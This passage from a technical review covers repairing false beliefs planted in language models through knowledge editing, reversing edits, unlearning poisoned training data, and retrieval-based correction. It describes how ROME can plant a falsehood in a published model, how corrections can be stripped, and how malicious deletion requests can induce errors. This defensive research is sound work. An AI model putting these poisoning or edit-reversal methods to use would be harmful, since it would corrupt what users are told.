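An edit counts as reversed if the original answer is again more probable than the planted one. The last column is a separate check that the model's first choice matches the unedited model's. A mask could pass both tests by learning which answers are common for certain kinds of question. To rule this out, the team tried the ROME masks on ten kinds of fact not used in training, and the masks still reversed 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2. Deleting weights can't add to a model the fact that Curie discovered radium, so these results are good evidence that the original facts had survived.

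Holmov and colleagues propose that the edit works by drawing the attention of later layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total that the following layers read. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution towards the answer rose from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention in the later layers passed this signal on. The later feed-forward networks behaved much as before, which suggests that they were still processing the original fact. The model gave the planted answer because its signal was much stronger. The extra attention largely disappeared when the researchers applied the mask.

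They also ran ROME with the mask already in place, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Their conclusion that edits need this mechanism is a little too strong, since more than a third of the edits still succeeded, and removing part of the layer that ROME writes to might hinder it for other reasons. The mechanism is clearest in GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's signal grew only modestly, and the extra attention appeared much later in the network.

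An edit meant to repair a model may only suppress the false belief. The cake model might say "350°F" while the weights that produced "450°F" remain in place and could produce it again if something weakens the edit. This is an inference, because every edit in the study turned a true fact into a false one, and a repair does the opposite. But ROME's arithmetic is the same in both directions, so there is no obvious reason why it would erase a false fact when it doesn't erase a true one. Even so, removing the edit wouldn't necessarily bring back 450°F if the model also retains the true temperature, as the poisoned models in Churina and colleagues' study sometimes seemed to.

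### Models that reason before they answer

A model that reasons at length has many chances to recall the old fact before it answers. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each edit was made alone and after a long series of edits.

| Method | Edited question, one edit | Dependent questions, one edit | Edited question, many edits | Dependent questions, many edits |
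|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 46.0 | 7.6 |
| Looking up the new fact | 85.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

Even a single edit failed more often than it succeeded. After many edits, AlphaEdit's average score across all the team's measures was 24.2, compared with 35.5 on the ordinary Llama 3.1 model. The researchers read individual answers and found that an edit could produce the right next word and still fail, because the model then went back to reasoning from its outdated knowledge. Some models invented plausible explanations to reconcile the old fact with the new one, and some lost track of the question.

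Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, found similar failures in models that reason about images. They tested fine-tuning, LoRA and WISE (which trains a substitute set of weights for edited facts), but not ROME or MEMIT. After any of the three edits, none of Vision-R1's outputs kept the required format, in which the reasoning comes first and the answer follows in its own section. Conventional scoring missed this damage because it fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and checked each prediction, so the model never had to reason.

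When a new fact contradicted a picture, the model often rejected the fact. In one test, the new fact was that a photograph of the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, showed Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognised the library and said so. Even with the new fact in the prompt, Vision-R1 accepted it in only 10.8% of one set of cases where it contradicted the picture, compared with 57.2% where there was no conflict.

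In the library example, the edit contradicted something the model correctly believed. A correction might do better, because the model's other knowledge could support it. But that knowledge doesn't always overcome a false belief, as Slocum's reasoning model showed with the cake temperature. If a cake model were repaired with ROME, it might start reasoning from the edited temperature, recall what it learned from the documents about hot ovens and frozen butter, and return to 450°F. None of these studies tested this case.

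### Damage from many edits

Each edit slightly disturbs other facts, and the disturbances add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes 2,000 sequential MEMIT edits to GPT-J. The model's accuracy on neighbouring facts fell steadily, and it also forgot some earlier edits, about a third as many as with ROME. AlphaEdit delays the damage; Suresh and Hariharan found that it stayed stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and their refusals of unsafe requests.

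Ren and colleagues suggest a geometric cause. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. They measure the relative size of an edit's effect along direction $k$ as

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the change that the edit causes along that direction, $\sigma_k$ reflects how much the activations normally vary along it, and $n$ is the number of inputs in the sample. If $R_k$ is above 1, the edit has changed the activations by more than their usual size. In Llama 3.1, the largest $\sigma_k$ in a layer was millions of times the smallest, so a change that is negligible along one direction can be enormous along another.

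$R_k$ correlated negatively with performance on the edited facts for MEMIT (−0.96) and ROME (−0.86). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance. The theory therefore fits the older methods better, and it doesn't establish that the weak directions carry anything the model needs.

An operator correcting one false belief needs far fewer than 5,000 edits, but a story such as the one about Australian arson arrests has to be split into several edits, and a public service may need new corrections every week. Even one edit with ROME can damage a model. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A single ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and in one case to more than 21 million. Llama 3.2's perplexity hardly changed.

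### When the falsehood was itself an edit

Someone can also use ROME to plant a falsehood in a downloaded model and then publish the altered copy. The falsehood comes from a calculated change to a few weights, so it is easier to find and remove than one learned from false documents, even for someone who has no copy of the original weights and doesn't know which fact changed.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, first tried to identify the planted answer. They made 600 edits of their own, inserted each edited matrix into the model, and trained another part of the model to output the planted answer. The trained model then identified the answer in new edits with 88–99% accuracy, depending on the model and the version of ROME, and did almost as well on kinds of fact that weren't in the training edits. Knowing that someone has planted "Glasgow" narrows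 the search considerably, though it doesn't reveal which question now produces that answer.

To reverse an edit, they used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Here $W'$ is the edited matrix and $r$ is its rank. Each $\sigma_i$ gives the size of a piece, and the column $u_i$ and row $v_i^\top$ give its direction. ROME adds one strong rank-one change, so the edit tends to end up in the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the first few pieces removed the claim that the Greek army has its headquarters in Glasgow, and the model answered "Athens" again.

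At best, the original answer returned for 94% of the edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. In Qwen2.5, the planted answer also survived about a quarter of the time. After the treatment, one Qwen model still said that Nissan had created the BMW 5 Series. The best number of pieces to delete varied between models, and the researchers chose it by comparing the results with the original answers, which someone repairing an edited model in practice wouldn't have. The treatment did little other harm, since treated Llama 3 models did as well as untreated edited ones on six general language tests.

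AlphaEdit's edits are harder to trace, and the tracing method identified the planted object in fewer than 3% of cases. Reversal still worked for 81% of the edits in GPT-2 XL and 64% in Llama 3, but it required deleting 475 and 2,162 pieces, respectively. The original facts therefore seem to survive AlphaEdit's edits as well, a question Holmov and colleagues had left for future work.

These methods probably wouldn't remove a belief that a model learned from documents, because ordinary training doesn't concentrate a fact in one strong piece of one matrix. But they could remove a correction. If a developer corrects the cake model with ROME and publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them could delete the largest pieces and possibly bring back the 450°F belief. If someone suspects that their copy was maliciously edited, the easiest remedy is to download the original model again, if it is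 still available, and restore every layer that differs.

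## Unlearning the documents that taught the belief

Replacing a model with an untouched copy undoes a malicious edit, and it undoes a belief learned from documents just as completely if someone kept a copy from before the bad training. Unlearning is useful when no such copy exists, or when going back to it would lose too much of what the model has learned since. Unlike counter-training and knowledge editing, unlearning doesn't require the right answer, so a developer can use it on a batch of unreliable pages without checking every claim in them.

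### Retraining and rolling back

The exact remedy is to delete the bad documents and retrain from scratch. This means repeating the whole training run if the falsehood was in the pretraining data, but it may be quick if the falsehood was in a fine-tuning set. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, fine-tuned summarisation models on up to 30,000 examples, and retraining without the poisoned ones took about 18 minutes.

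Rolling back means returning to a version of the model saved before training reached the first bad document and repeating only the later training on cleaned data. The cake model is the easiest case because Slocum's team trained only a LoRA add-on, and removing it restores the original Llama 3.3. A falsehood scattered across a web crawl is much harder to roll back, because it may have appeared in the training data early in pretraining and many times since. Developers can prepare for this with a scheme called SISA, which splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. Only the models whose parts contain bad documents then need retraining. But developers have to plan for SISA before training, so it can't help with an ordinary model already in use.

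Retraining and rolling back also fail if the developer misses some of the bad documents, because the model relearns the falsehood from the ones that remain. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the images used to train a classifier. Removing 80% of the manipulated images and retraining was not enough to remove their effect. The same could easily happen with text. If a developer found 80% of the 40,000 cake documents, 8,000 would remain, which is within the range that Slocum's team typically needed to implant a claim.

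### What approximate unlearning aims for

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead of replacing it, using a forget set and usually a retain set. Let $D$ be all the training data, $S$ the forget set, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the output of the unlearning method. A standard definition, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, attribute to earlier work, requires that for every set $R$ of possible weights

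$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta,$$

and that the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. $A(D \setminus S)$ is a model retrained without the forget set. The definition compares probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the harder it is to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. The usual methods for large neural networks don't come with a proof that they meet this standard.

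Even a method that met the definition perfectly might leave a false belief in place. If the forget set contains half of the pages that give 450°F, a model retrained without them still learns the figure from the other half, and the definition requires the unlearned model to behave in the same way. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything of the kind that the examples represent. The two coincide only when the forget set is complete. A developer correcting a false belief needs unlearning, while someone who asks a company to delete their personal data needs untraining.

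Under this definition, an unlearned model should still do well on parts of the forget set. Most of a false cake recipe is ordinary English about flour, eggs and sugar, which a model that had never trained on the recipe would still predict well. Unlearning should remove only what the model learned from the recipe itself.

### Pushing the false answer down

Ordinary training changes the weights to make a text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, by minimising

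$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. Nothing in this loss says when to stop, because a logarithm can fall without limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models soon collapsed under it and wrote gibberish.

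Their alternative, negative preference optimisation or NPO, compares the model with its own starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ is positive. Differentiating this loss gives the same update as gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight

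$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $r$ is 1, so $W$ is 1 and the two methods behave identically. As the false answer becomes less likely, $r$ and $W$ both approach zero and the pushing stops.

To compare gradient ascent with NPO, suppose that "450°F" is a single token with a starting probability of 0.9. The model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the score of a token with probability $p$ by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, and NPO multiplies this amount by $W$.

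| Probability of "450°F" | Push from gradient ascent | Push from NPO with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent makes its largest updates once the false answer has almost gone, when they can only change the rest of the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) scales those updates by a weight $W$, and a smaller $\beta$ makes it more like gradient ascent. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) used a $\beta$ of 0.1, at which $W$ is still 0.77 when the false answer's probability has fallen a hundredfold. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

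In practice, developers add a second term that trains the model normally on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues tested the combination on TOFU, a collection of questions about 200 invented authors. When Llama 2 had to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with a retain set was the only method that came statistically close to a retrained model and largely preserved other abilities. Training the model instead to answer "I don't know" made it also claim not to know common facts.

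### Whether the true fact comes back

To pass the RESTOR test, a model must give the true answer again after unlearning, whereas a model made to forget an invented author only has to lose what it learned about that author. Rezaei and colleagues collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of them. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. They continued pretraining Llama-3 8B on these passages, then gave the unlearning methods the same passages as a forget set and ordinary web text as a retain set. None of the methods received any documents containing the correct facts.

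The researchers also varied how much accurate but unrelated material they mixed into the passages, on a scale from 0 to 5. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested a method based on KL divergence, which moves the model's predictions on the false passages as far as possible from those of the corrupted model. The clean model answered 65.8% of the questions correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after corruption and after each method.

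| Unrelated material | Corrupted | Gradient ascent | KL divergence | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 1 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 64.9 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 62.8 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 42.0 | 63.4 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |

NPO brought accuracy almost back to its original level in every setting, while gradient ascent always left the model worse than the false documents had. The unrelated material made the false passages more damaging, perhaps by making them longer and more varied.

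At level 4, the researchers looked separately at the questions that the clean model had answered correctly and the corrupted model had not.

| Method | True answer recovered | Falsehood replaced by another wrong answer | Falsehood unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL divergence | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

Gradient ascent, KL divergence and NPO each removed the falsehood about 90% of the time, so a test of removal alone would have scored them about equally. But gradient ascent also spoiled 32% of the answers that had survived the corruption, and KL divergence spoiled 26%, compared with under 4% for NPO.

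NPO looks slightly better by overall accuracy than by these shares. Facts that the clean model knew can account for at most about 59 of the 63.4 points, so the rest must come from questions that the clean model got wrong. Those extra correct answers are welcome, but they aren't strictly restoration, because the clean model didn't give them.

NPO can recover the true answer without being given it, probably because the true fact survives in the weights as the false one's strongest competitor. Churina's readings of the middle layers also suggested this. As the false answer becomes less likely, other answers become more likely, and NPO stops lowering the false answer's probability before it damages the competitor. Rezaei and colleagues found that gradient ascent instead raised the probability of other plausible answers. NPO also restored facts more often when the clean model knew that kind of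 fact well. It recovered most answers about citizenship and languages, but few about causes of death or awards.

The conditions favoured repair. The methods received every false passage, and the model had learned the true facts long before the false ones. The corruption and the unlearning both adjusted the same kind of LoRA add-on. The researchers also chose each method's settings using true answers to a tenth of the facts, so a developer who knew no true answers might get worse results. The test consisted of direct questions, and Tian and Rizoiu found that answers to such questions are a poor guide to a model's decisions.

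None of the methods undid a cruder form of corruption. The researchers took passages based on Wikipedia and replaced common names with those of five people in the test, so that a passage about someone called John became one about Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. After unlearning, it was 32.4% with gradient ascent, 28.4% with KL divergence and 31.2% with NPO. The passages attached many unrelated details to each name, so there was no single false answer to suppress. A faulty data-processing program could introduce similar errors by accident if it merged people who share a name.

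### Finding the documents

RESTOR's methods started with a complete list of false passages, but an operator usually starts with one bad answer. Influence functions are the standard tool for working back from an answer to the training data. They estimate how the loss on a test example $z_t$ would change if training had given slightly more weight to a training example $z_i$:

$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla L(z_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i).$$

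The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss on an example rises fastest as the weights change, and $H$ describes how the overall training loss curves around the current weights. If the gradients of the two examples point in related directions, the influence is large. For a language model, $H$ is too big to invert, so researchers approximate it.

Influence estimates often miss the training examples that caused an error. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, found that even leading methods identified only a few of the poisoned images behind a classifier's mistake. They instead measured how each training image's influence changed when they altered the test image, for example by blurring it and giving it a random label. The influence of poisoned images dropped consistently, while that of clean images showed no clear trend. In one experiment, this separated 125 poisoned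 images from 49,875 clean ones. The method needs just one example of the bad behaviour. A version for text might replace "450°F" in a false sentence with random temperatures and look for documents whose influence disappears, though this is only a guess from results on images.

Influence estimates are less helpful for widely repeated claims because they measure the effect of a single example. When 40,000 documents contain the same claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. If developers can already state the false claim, it may be better to search the data for pages on its topic, such as baking temperatures, and have a language model check each one. They can't search for a falsehood they haven't noticed, so they need influence estimates most when they can't identify the specific claim that is wrong.

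Unlearning only the false sentences can work better than unlearning whole pages. When Rezaei and colleagues used passages with the unrelated material removed, accuracy at level 4 rose from 42.0% to 57.7% after KL divergence and from 35.3% to 47.5% after gradient ascent. Accuracy after NPO, which was already higher, fell slightly from 63.4% to 60.5%. Unlearning clean documents by mistake can also reduce accuracy. In the image experiments of Li and colleagues, some unlearning methods greatly reduced the model's accuracy when the forget set contained many clean examples, whereas full retraining reduced it little.

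### Working from an incomplete forget set

If the developer has found only some of the bad documents, the retain set probably contains others. Training on it then teaches the falsehood while unlearning removes it. Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, avoids this by not training at all. It estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ is for the forget set, $F_i$, and for the training data as a whole, $G_i$. Where $F_i > \alpha G_i$, it shrinks the weight:

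$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\left(\frac{\lambda G_i}{F_i},\, 1\right)\theta_i.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ control how many weights the method changes and by how much. The undiscovered poison hardly affects $G_i$ because it makes up a tiny part of all the data.

Goel and colleagues compared SSD with other methods on two kinds of manipulation. In one, a small white patch in the corner of an image made the classifier give a fixed wrong label. SSD removed this effect with only a tenth of the manipulated images identified, but it also reduced general accuracy. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved SSD's importance estimates and choice of settings. Their version returned 93.7% of triggered images to the right label, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining, averaged over tests in which they had identified anywhere from one to all of the poisoned images.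 General accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for SSD.

SSD will probably not work as well on false beliefs. A white patch has nothing to do with the rest of the task, so a few weights may handle it almost alone. SSD failed completely in Goel's other test, where half of the cats were labeled "dog" and half of the dogs were labeled "cat", an error much closer to a false fact in a textbook. A false cooking temperature shares its weights with true facts about cooking, so dampening those weights is likely to either leave the belief in place or damage the true facts.

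### How well unlearning removes poisoning

Unlearning can fail even when the forget set is complete. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods across image classifiers and language models, giving the methods every poisoned example. No method removed the effects of all the attacks, even with generous computing time, and they concluded that existing methods offered "limited benefit over retraining".

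In one especially strict test, they added random noise to some training examples and kept a record of it. The noise doesn't visibly change the model's behavior, but it leaves a slight statistical trace that they could detect by comparing the noise with the model's gradients. Perfect unlearning would leave no such trace. RESTOR measures only whether the right answer has returned, so NPO's good results there don't conflict with this finding. An operator who wants the right baking temperature may be satisfied with RESTOR's easier standard, as long as the tests cover more than the direct answer. Wang and colleagues tested 13 unlearning methods and found that models still recalled the targeted facts when the wording changed.

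Later work found a more basic fault in gradient ascent. Good and bad documents have much in common, so making one kind less likely also affects the other. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) showed that combining ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set can leave a model further than it started from one retrained without the forget set. A mathematical analysis of a simple classifier showed that this can happen from the first step, in which case stopping early doesn't help. In experiments with larger image classifiers, most runs either changed the model little or broke it. A few runs looked successful, but identifying them required comparison with retrained models, which would make unlearning unnecessary.

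*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* reports much better results from gradient ascent under tighter control. Thota and Nilizadeh poisoned the training examples of nine summarisation models, each example being a document paired with its summary. Some of the false summaries changed a single name, date or number. The repair had three steps:

1. Estimate the influence of every training pair on 1,000 clean examples and keep the most influential fifth.
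2. Flag the pairs in that group whose summaries look wrong, for example because they contradict their documents.
3. Run at most 50 small steps of gradient ascent on the flagged pairs, and return to an earlier version if summary quality falls below 95% of its original level.

When a tenth of the pairs were poisoned, unlearning removed the bad behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, and in 85.6% for false facts. Summary quality barely changed. Estimating the influence took 14 minutes and unlearning took another 14, while retraining without the flagged pairs took 18 minutes and removed the behaviour in every case. Where retraining is this quick, unlearning has no advantage. It may save time on larger models, where the researchers estimate that the influence scores would take about three hours and each round of unlearning eight minutes, compared with several hours for each retraining.

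The abstract's claim that unlearning restores "up to 96% of original behavior" refers to a different measure, which is whether the models copy sentences from the documents or rephrase them. The poisoned models had begun to copy, and unlearning largely reversed this change. An attacker can also make the poisoned pairs harder to find by spreading them across high, medium and low influence, which reduced the share the detector caught from 90.4% to 73.8%. The paper puts the effectiveness of unlearning against attacks designed to evade it at 78–82% in the introduction but 89–91% in the detailed results.

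A summarisation model also has the true fact in the document it is summarising, so to recover it only has to stop distorting that document. The cake model has to recall 350°F from its own weights. We can therefore infer little from these results about whether gradient ascent could repair the cake model, and RESTOR suggests that the method would do badly.

*MUBox* (2025) also found that the success of unlearning in image classifiers varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

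### Secrets and errors

Much of the research on unlearning began with privacy. If a model has memorised somebody's telephone number, unlearning succeeds if the model then gives a wrong number or refuses to answer. But if a model has learned a false baking temperature, a different wrong temperature is no improvement. Goel and colleagues point out that removing accurate private data usually makes a model somewhat worse, whereas removing errors should make it better. Some privacy methods deliberately push the model's answers about the data to be forgotten towards random guessing, which makes them unsuitable for correcting false beliefs.

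Unlearning for privacy also has to meet a stricter standard, because a secret that an attacker can still extract has not been removed, however rarely the model reveals it. When correcting a false belief, a faint trace of 450°F does no harm as long as the model reliably uses 350°F, although later training might strengthen the trace again.

Unlearning can correct an error by itself only when the model learned the truth from other documents. It probably did for baking temperatures, but probably not for the founding date of a small company that appears on only three web pages, all of which give the wrong date. In the company's case, unlearning can at best lead the model to say "I don't know", and the developer has to supply the right date some other way.

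The mathematics of NPO offers a natural way to do this. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

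Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. NPO leaves out the preferred answer, but a developer who knows the truth could put it back, with "350°F" as $y_w$ and "450°F" as $y_l$. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while both become less likely. Adding ordinary training on the true answer would guard against that. Zhang and colleagues tried DPO on TOFU with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, and RESTOR didn't include DPO, so neither study shows how well DPO would replace a false fact with a true one.

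### Malicious unlearning requests

A company that deletes training data on request gives outsiders some control over its model. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who pose as ordinary users and choose their deletion requests to cause errors. In tests on models that classify the sentiment of short texts, deleting 1–5% of the training data in this way made some of the targeted answers wrong, and the models gave coherent reasoning for the wrong answers. The chosen requests did more damage than random ones, and the attack often worked on a model the attacker had not seen. The experiments used fairly small models and targeted only 20 texts at a time, so they show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how common or serious it would be.

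Deletion requests can also be designed to waste money. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack from *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld. It targets methods that guarantee a limit on how far the unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. The attacker contributes data that pushes the error past this limit when the company deletes it, which forces a full retraining.

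A developer correcting false beliefs is less exposed to malicious unlearning requests than one who must honour every privacy request, because nobody is entitled to have a document unlearned just by calling it false. But if the developer acts on public error reports without checking them, someone who wanted a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F could get accurate cookbooks unlearned by reporting them as false.

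## Correcting answers with retrieved documents and system prompts

Counter-training, editing and unlearning all change the weights, so the bakery chain can't use them. It can only change the text the model receives before it answers. A new line in the system prompt takes effect from the next conversation, and a new page in the document store does so as soon as the search index includes it. These changes are also the quickest options for a developer, and can protect users during the days or weeks that a repair to the weights may take.

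Retrieved documents and system prompts don't change the model's weights, so a request that reaches the model without the correction will probably get the old answer. One customer's correction also doesn't fix the answers that other customers of the same model get.

### From the question to the page

Suppose a customer asks how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake. In a typical retrieval-grounded system, the application turns the question into a search query, and a retriever picks the passages that match it best. The application then adds those passages to the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. A failure at any of these steps can keep the correction out of the answer.

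In many applications, the model controls when to search, and nothing obvious would prompt it to check a false figure it has learned, so sometimes no search happens. The risk is probably greatest when the fact is incidental to the request. For example, a request for smart-oven code doesn't look like a question about baking, so the application may never fetch the page with the right temperature.

A search can also find the wrong page. Retrievers commonly compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 facts from the database Wikidata and generated a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each. With a small standard model, the embeddings of all three kinds of sentence overlapped in one cluster, and with a larger model they separated only partly. So "Bake the cake at 450°F"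 and "bake the cake at 350°F" may match the customer's query about equally well. The embeddings do contain some information about truth, because the team could train a simple projection on them that pulled the contradictions away from the paraphrases, but ordinary search doesn't include this step.

A search of the open web may return the same pages from which the model learned the falsehood. The retrieved text then matches the model's false belief, so a system that looks for conflicts between the two won't detect the error. Searching a small, carefully checked source, such as a cookbook, mostly avoids this problem.

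A retrieved page may also be accurate but about something else. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes a German case in which Google's AI-written search summaries accused several companies of misconduct, based on information about unrelated companies.

### When memory overrides the page

A model can still answer from memory when its prompt contains the correct information. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) edited passages to contradict answers that models had memorised. With ordinary prompting, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave the passage's answer in 58–78% of cases. The passages in this test were false and the memorised answers true, which is the reverse of correcting a false belief, but in both situations the model has to set aside what it learned in training.

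In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) used the logit lens to find the layers at which a model's memory overrides a retrieved page. In one example, the model was asked what year Britain's right-to-buy housing scheme began and answered 1979, although the page gave 1980. In 282 of the 500 conflicts they examined between page and memory, the right answer was the model's top candidate at some layer but not in the final output. It lost its lead in the intermediate or later layers in 154 of those cases, and only at the last layer in the other 128.

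Ma and colleagues think feed-forward networks in the later layers overwrite the page's answer with a memorised one. This fits the readings of Churina and colleagues, in which a planted answer often overtook the true one late in the network. But the count of 282 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a candidate can lead briefly during ordinary processing, as the researchers acknowledge, and the count doesn't show how often wrong answers also led temporarily.

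Their remedy runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instructions, and picks out the word that the full prompt most favours, provided that the model also attends to that word in the prompt. Some layers' feed-forward output $u$ pushes against this word. In those layers, the method changes the output to

$$u' = u - \alpha\,\frac{u^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w,$$

where $w$ is the direction that makes the word more likely. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 cancels the push, and a larger value turns it into a push in favour of the word. Unlike ROME, the method doesn't need anyone to supply the right answer.

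FIDES adjusts only the final scores. It also runs the model twice, with and without the page, and combines the scores for each possible next token:

$$z = (1 + \alpha)\,z_{\text{page}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{no page}}.$$

Suppose the cake model gives "350" a score of 5 and "450" a score of 6 with the cookbook page, and scores of 2 and 7 without it. The page helps, but the model still answers 450. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined scores are 8 for "350" and 5 for "450", so the model answers 350. Earlier methods used one value of $\alpha$ for the whole answer, but FIDES recalculates it at every token because the conflict is mostly over a few names and numbers. On one test, this raised the share of answers that followed the page from 70.2% to 88.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

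The bakery chain can't use either method unless its provider offers it, because CoRect changes the model's activations and FIDES needs the scores for every token. Both methods also favour the page whether or not it is true, and Yu and colleagues warn that FIDES will follow a wrong page.

### When the page is wrong

Pham and Tran (2026) recall in *Don't Pick a Winner* that in May 2024 a search engine's AI answers told people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. The system had found a forum joke and a satirical article and repeated them.

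Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, measured this kind of failure in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a test meant as a worst case, they gave the model passages asserting common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and it answered 15.0% of the questions correctly. In a larger test, they made subtler changes to 2,250 passages, such as swapping a name or shifting a date, and accuracy was 63.0%.

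Asking the model to reason step by step barely helped, with accuracy at 63.7%. Telling it to use the passages but override them where they conflicted with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%. A longer procedure raised it to 78.1% by having the model write down the passage's answer and its own, compare them, find the premise on which they disagreed, and only then decide.

The override instruction could harm the cake model. That model treats 450°F as an established fact about baking, so the instruction would encourage it to overrule an accurate cookbook. The advice works when the model's memory is more reliable than the retrieved document, but an operator who has just found an implanted belief knows that this isn't true on that topic.

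### Weighing the page against memory

How much to trust the page depends on how often each source is right. Suppose the pages in a document store are right 90% of the time and the model's memory is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The page and the memory disagree, and exactly one of them is right. The chance that the page is right and the memory wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The page is therefore right with probability

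$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.07} \approx 0.79.$$

Now suppose the operator knows that the memory is poisoned on this topic and right only 5% of the time. The calculation becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.855}{0.860} \approx 0.99.$$

The retrieved page deserves more trust only because the operator has learned that the model's memory is unreliable. Under these assumptions, it is better to rely on the page whenever pages are right more often than the model's memory, so even a mediocre website is a better source than a poisoned memory.

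The figure of 0.99 depends heavily on the assumption that one of the two sources is right. Both could be wrong, with the page giving 400°F and the memory 450°F. If two wrong sources never agree, the probabilities that the page is right fall to 0.27/0.37, or 0.73, and 0.855/0.955, or 0.90. The second figure is almost the same as the page's ordinary reliability, because disagreement with a source that is nearly always wrong is only weak evidence that the page is right. The two sources' errors may also not be independent, since a web page and a model can both have got their error from the same place.

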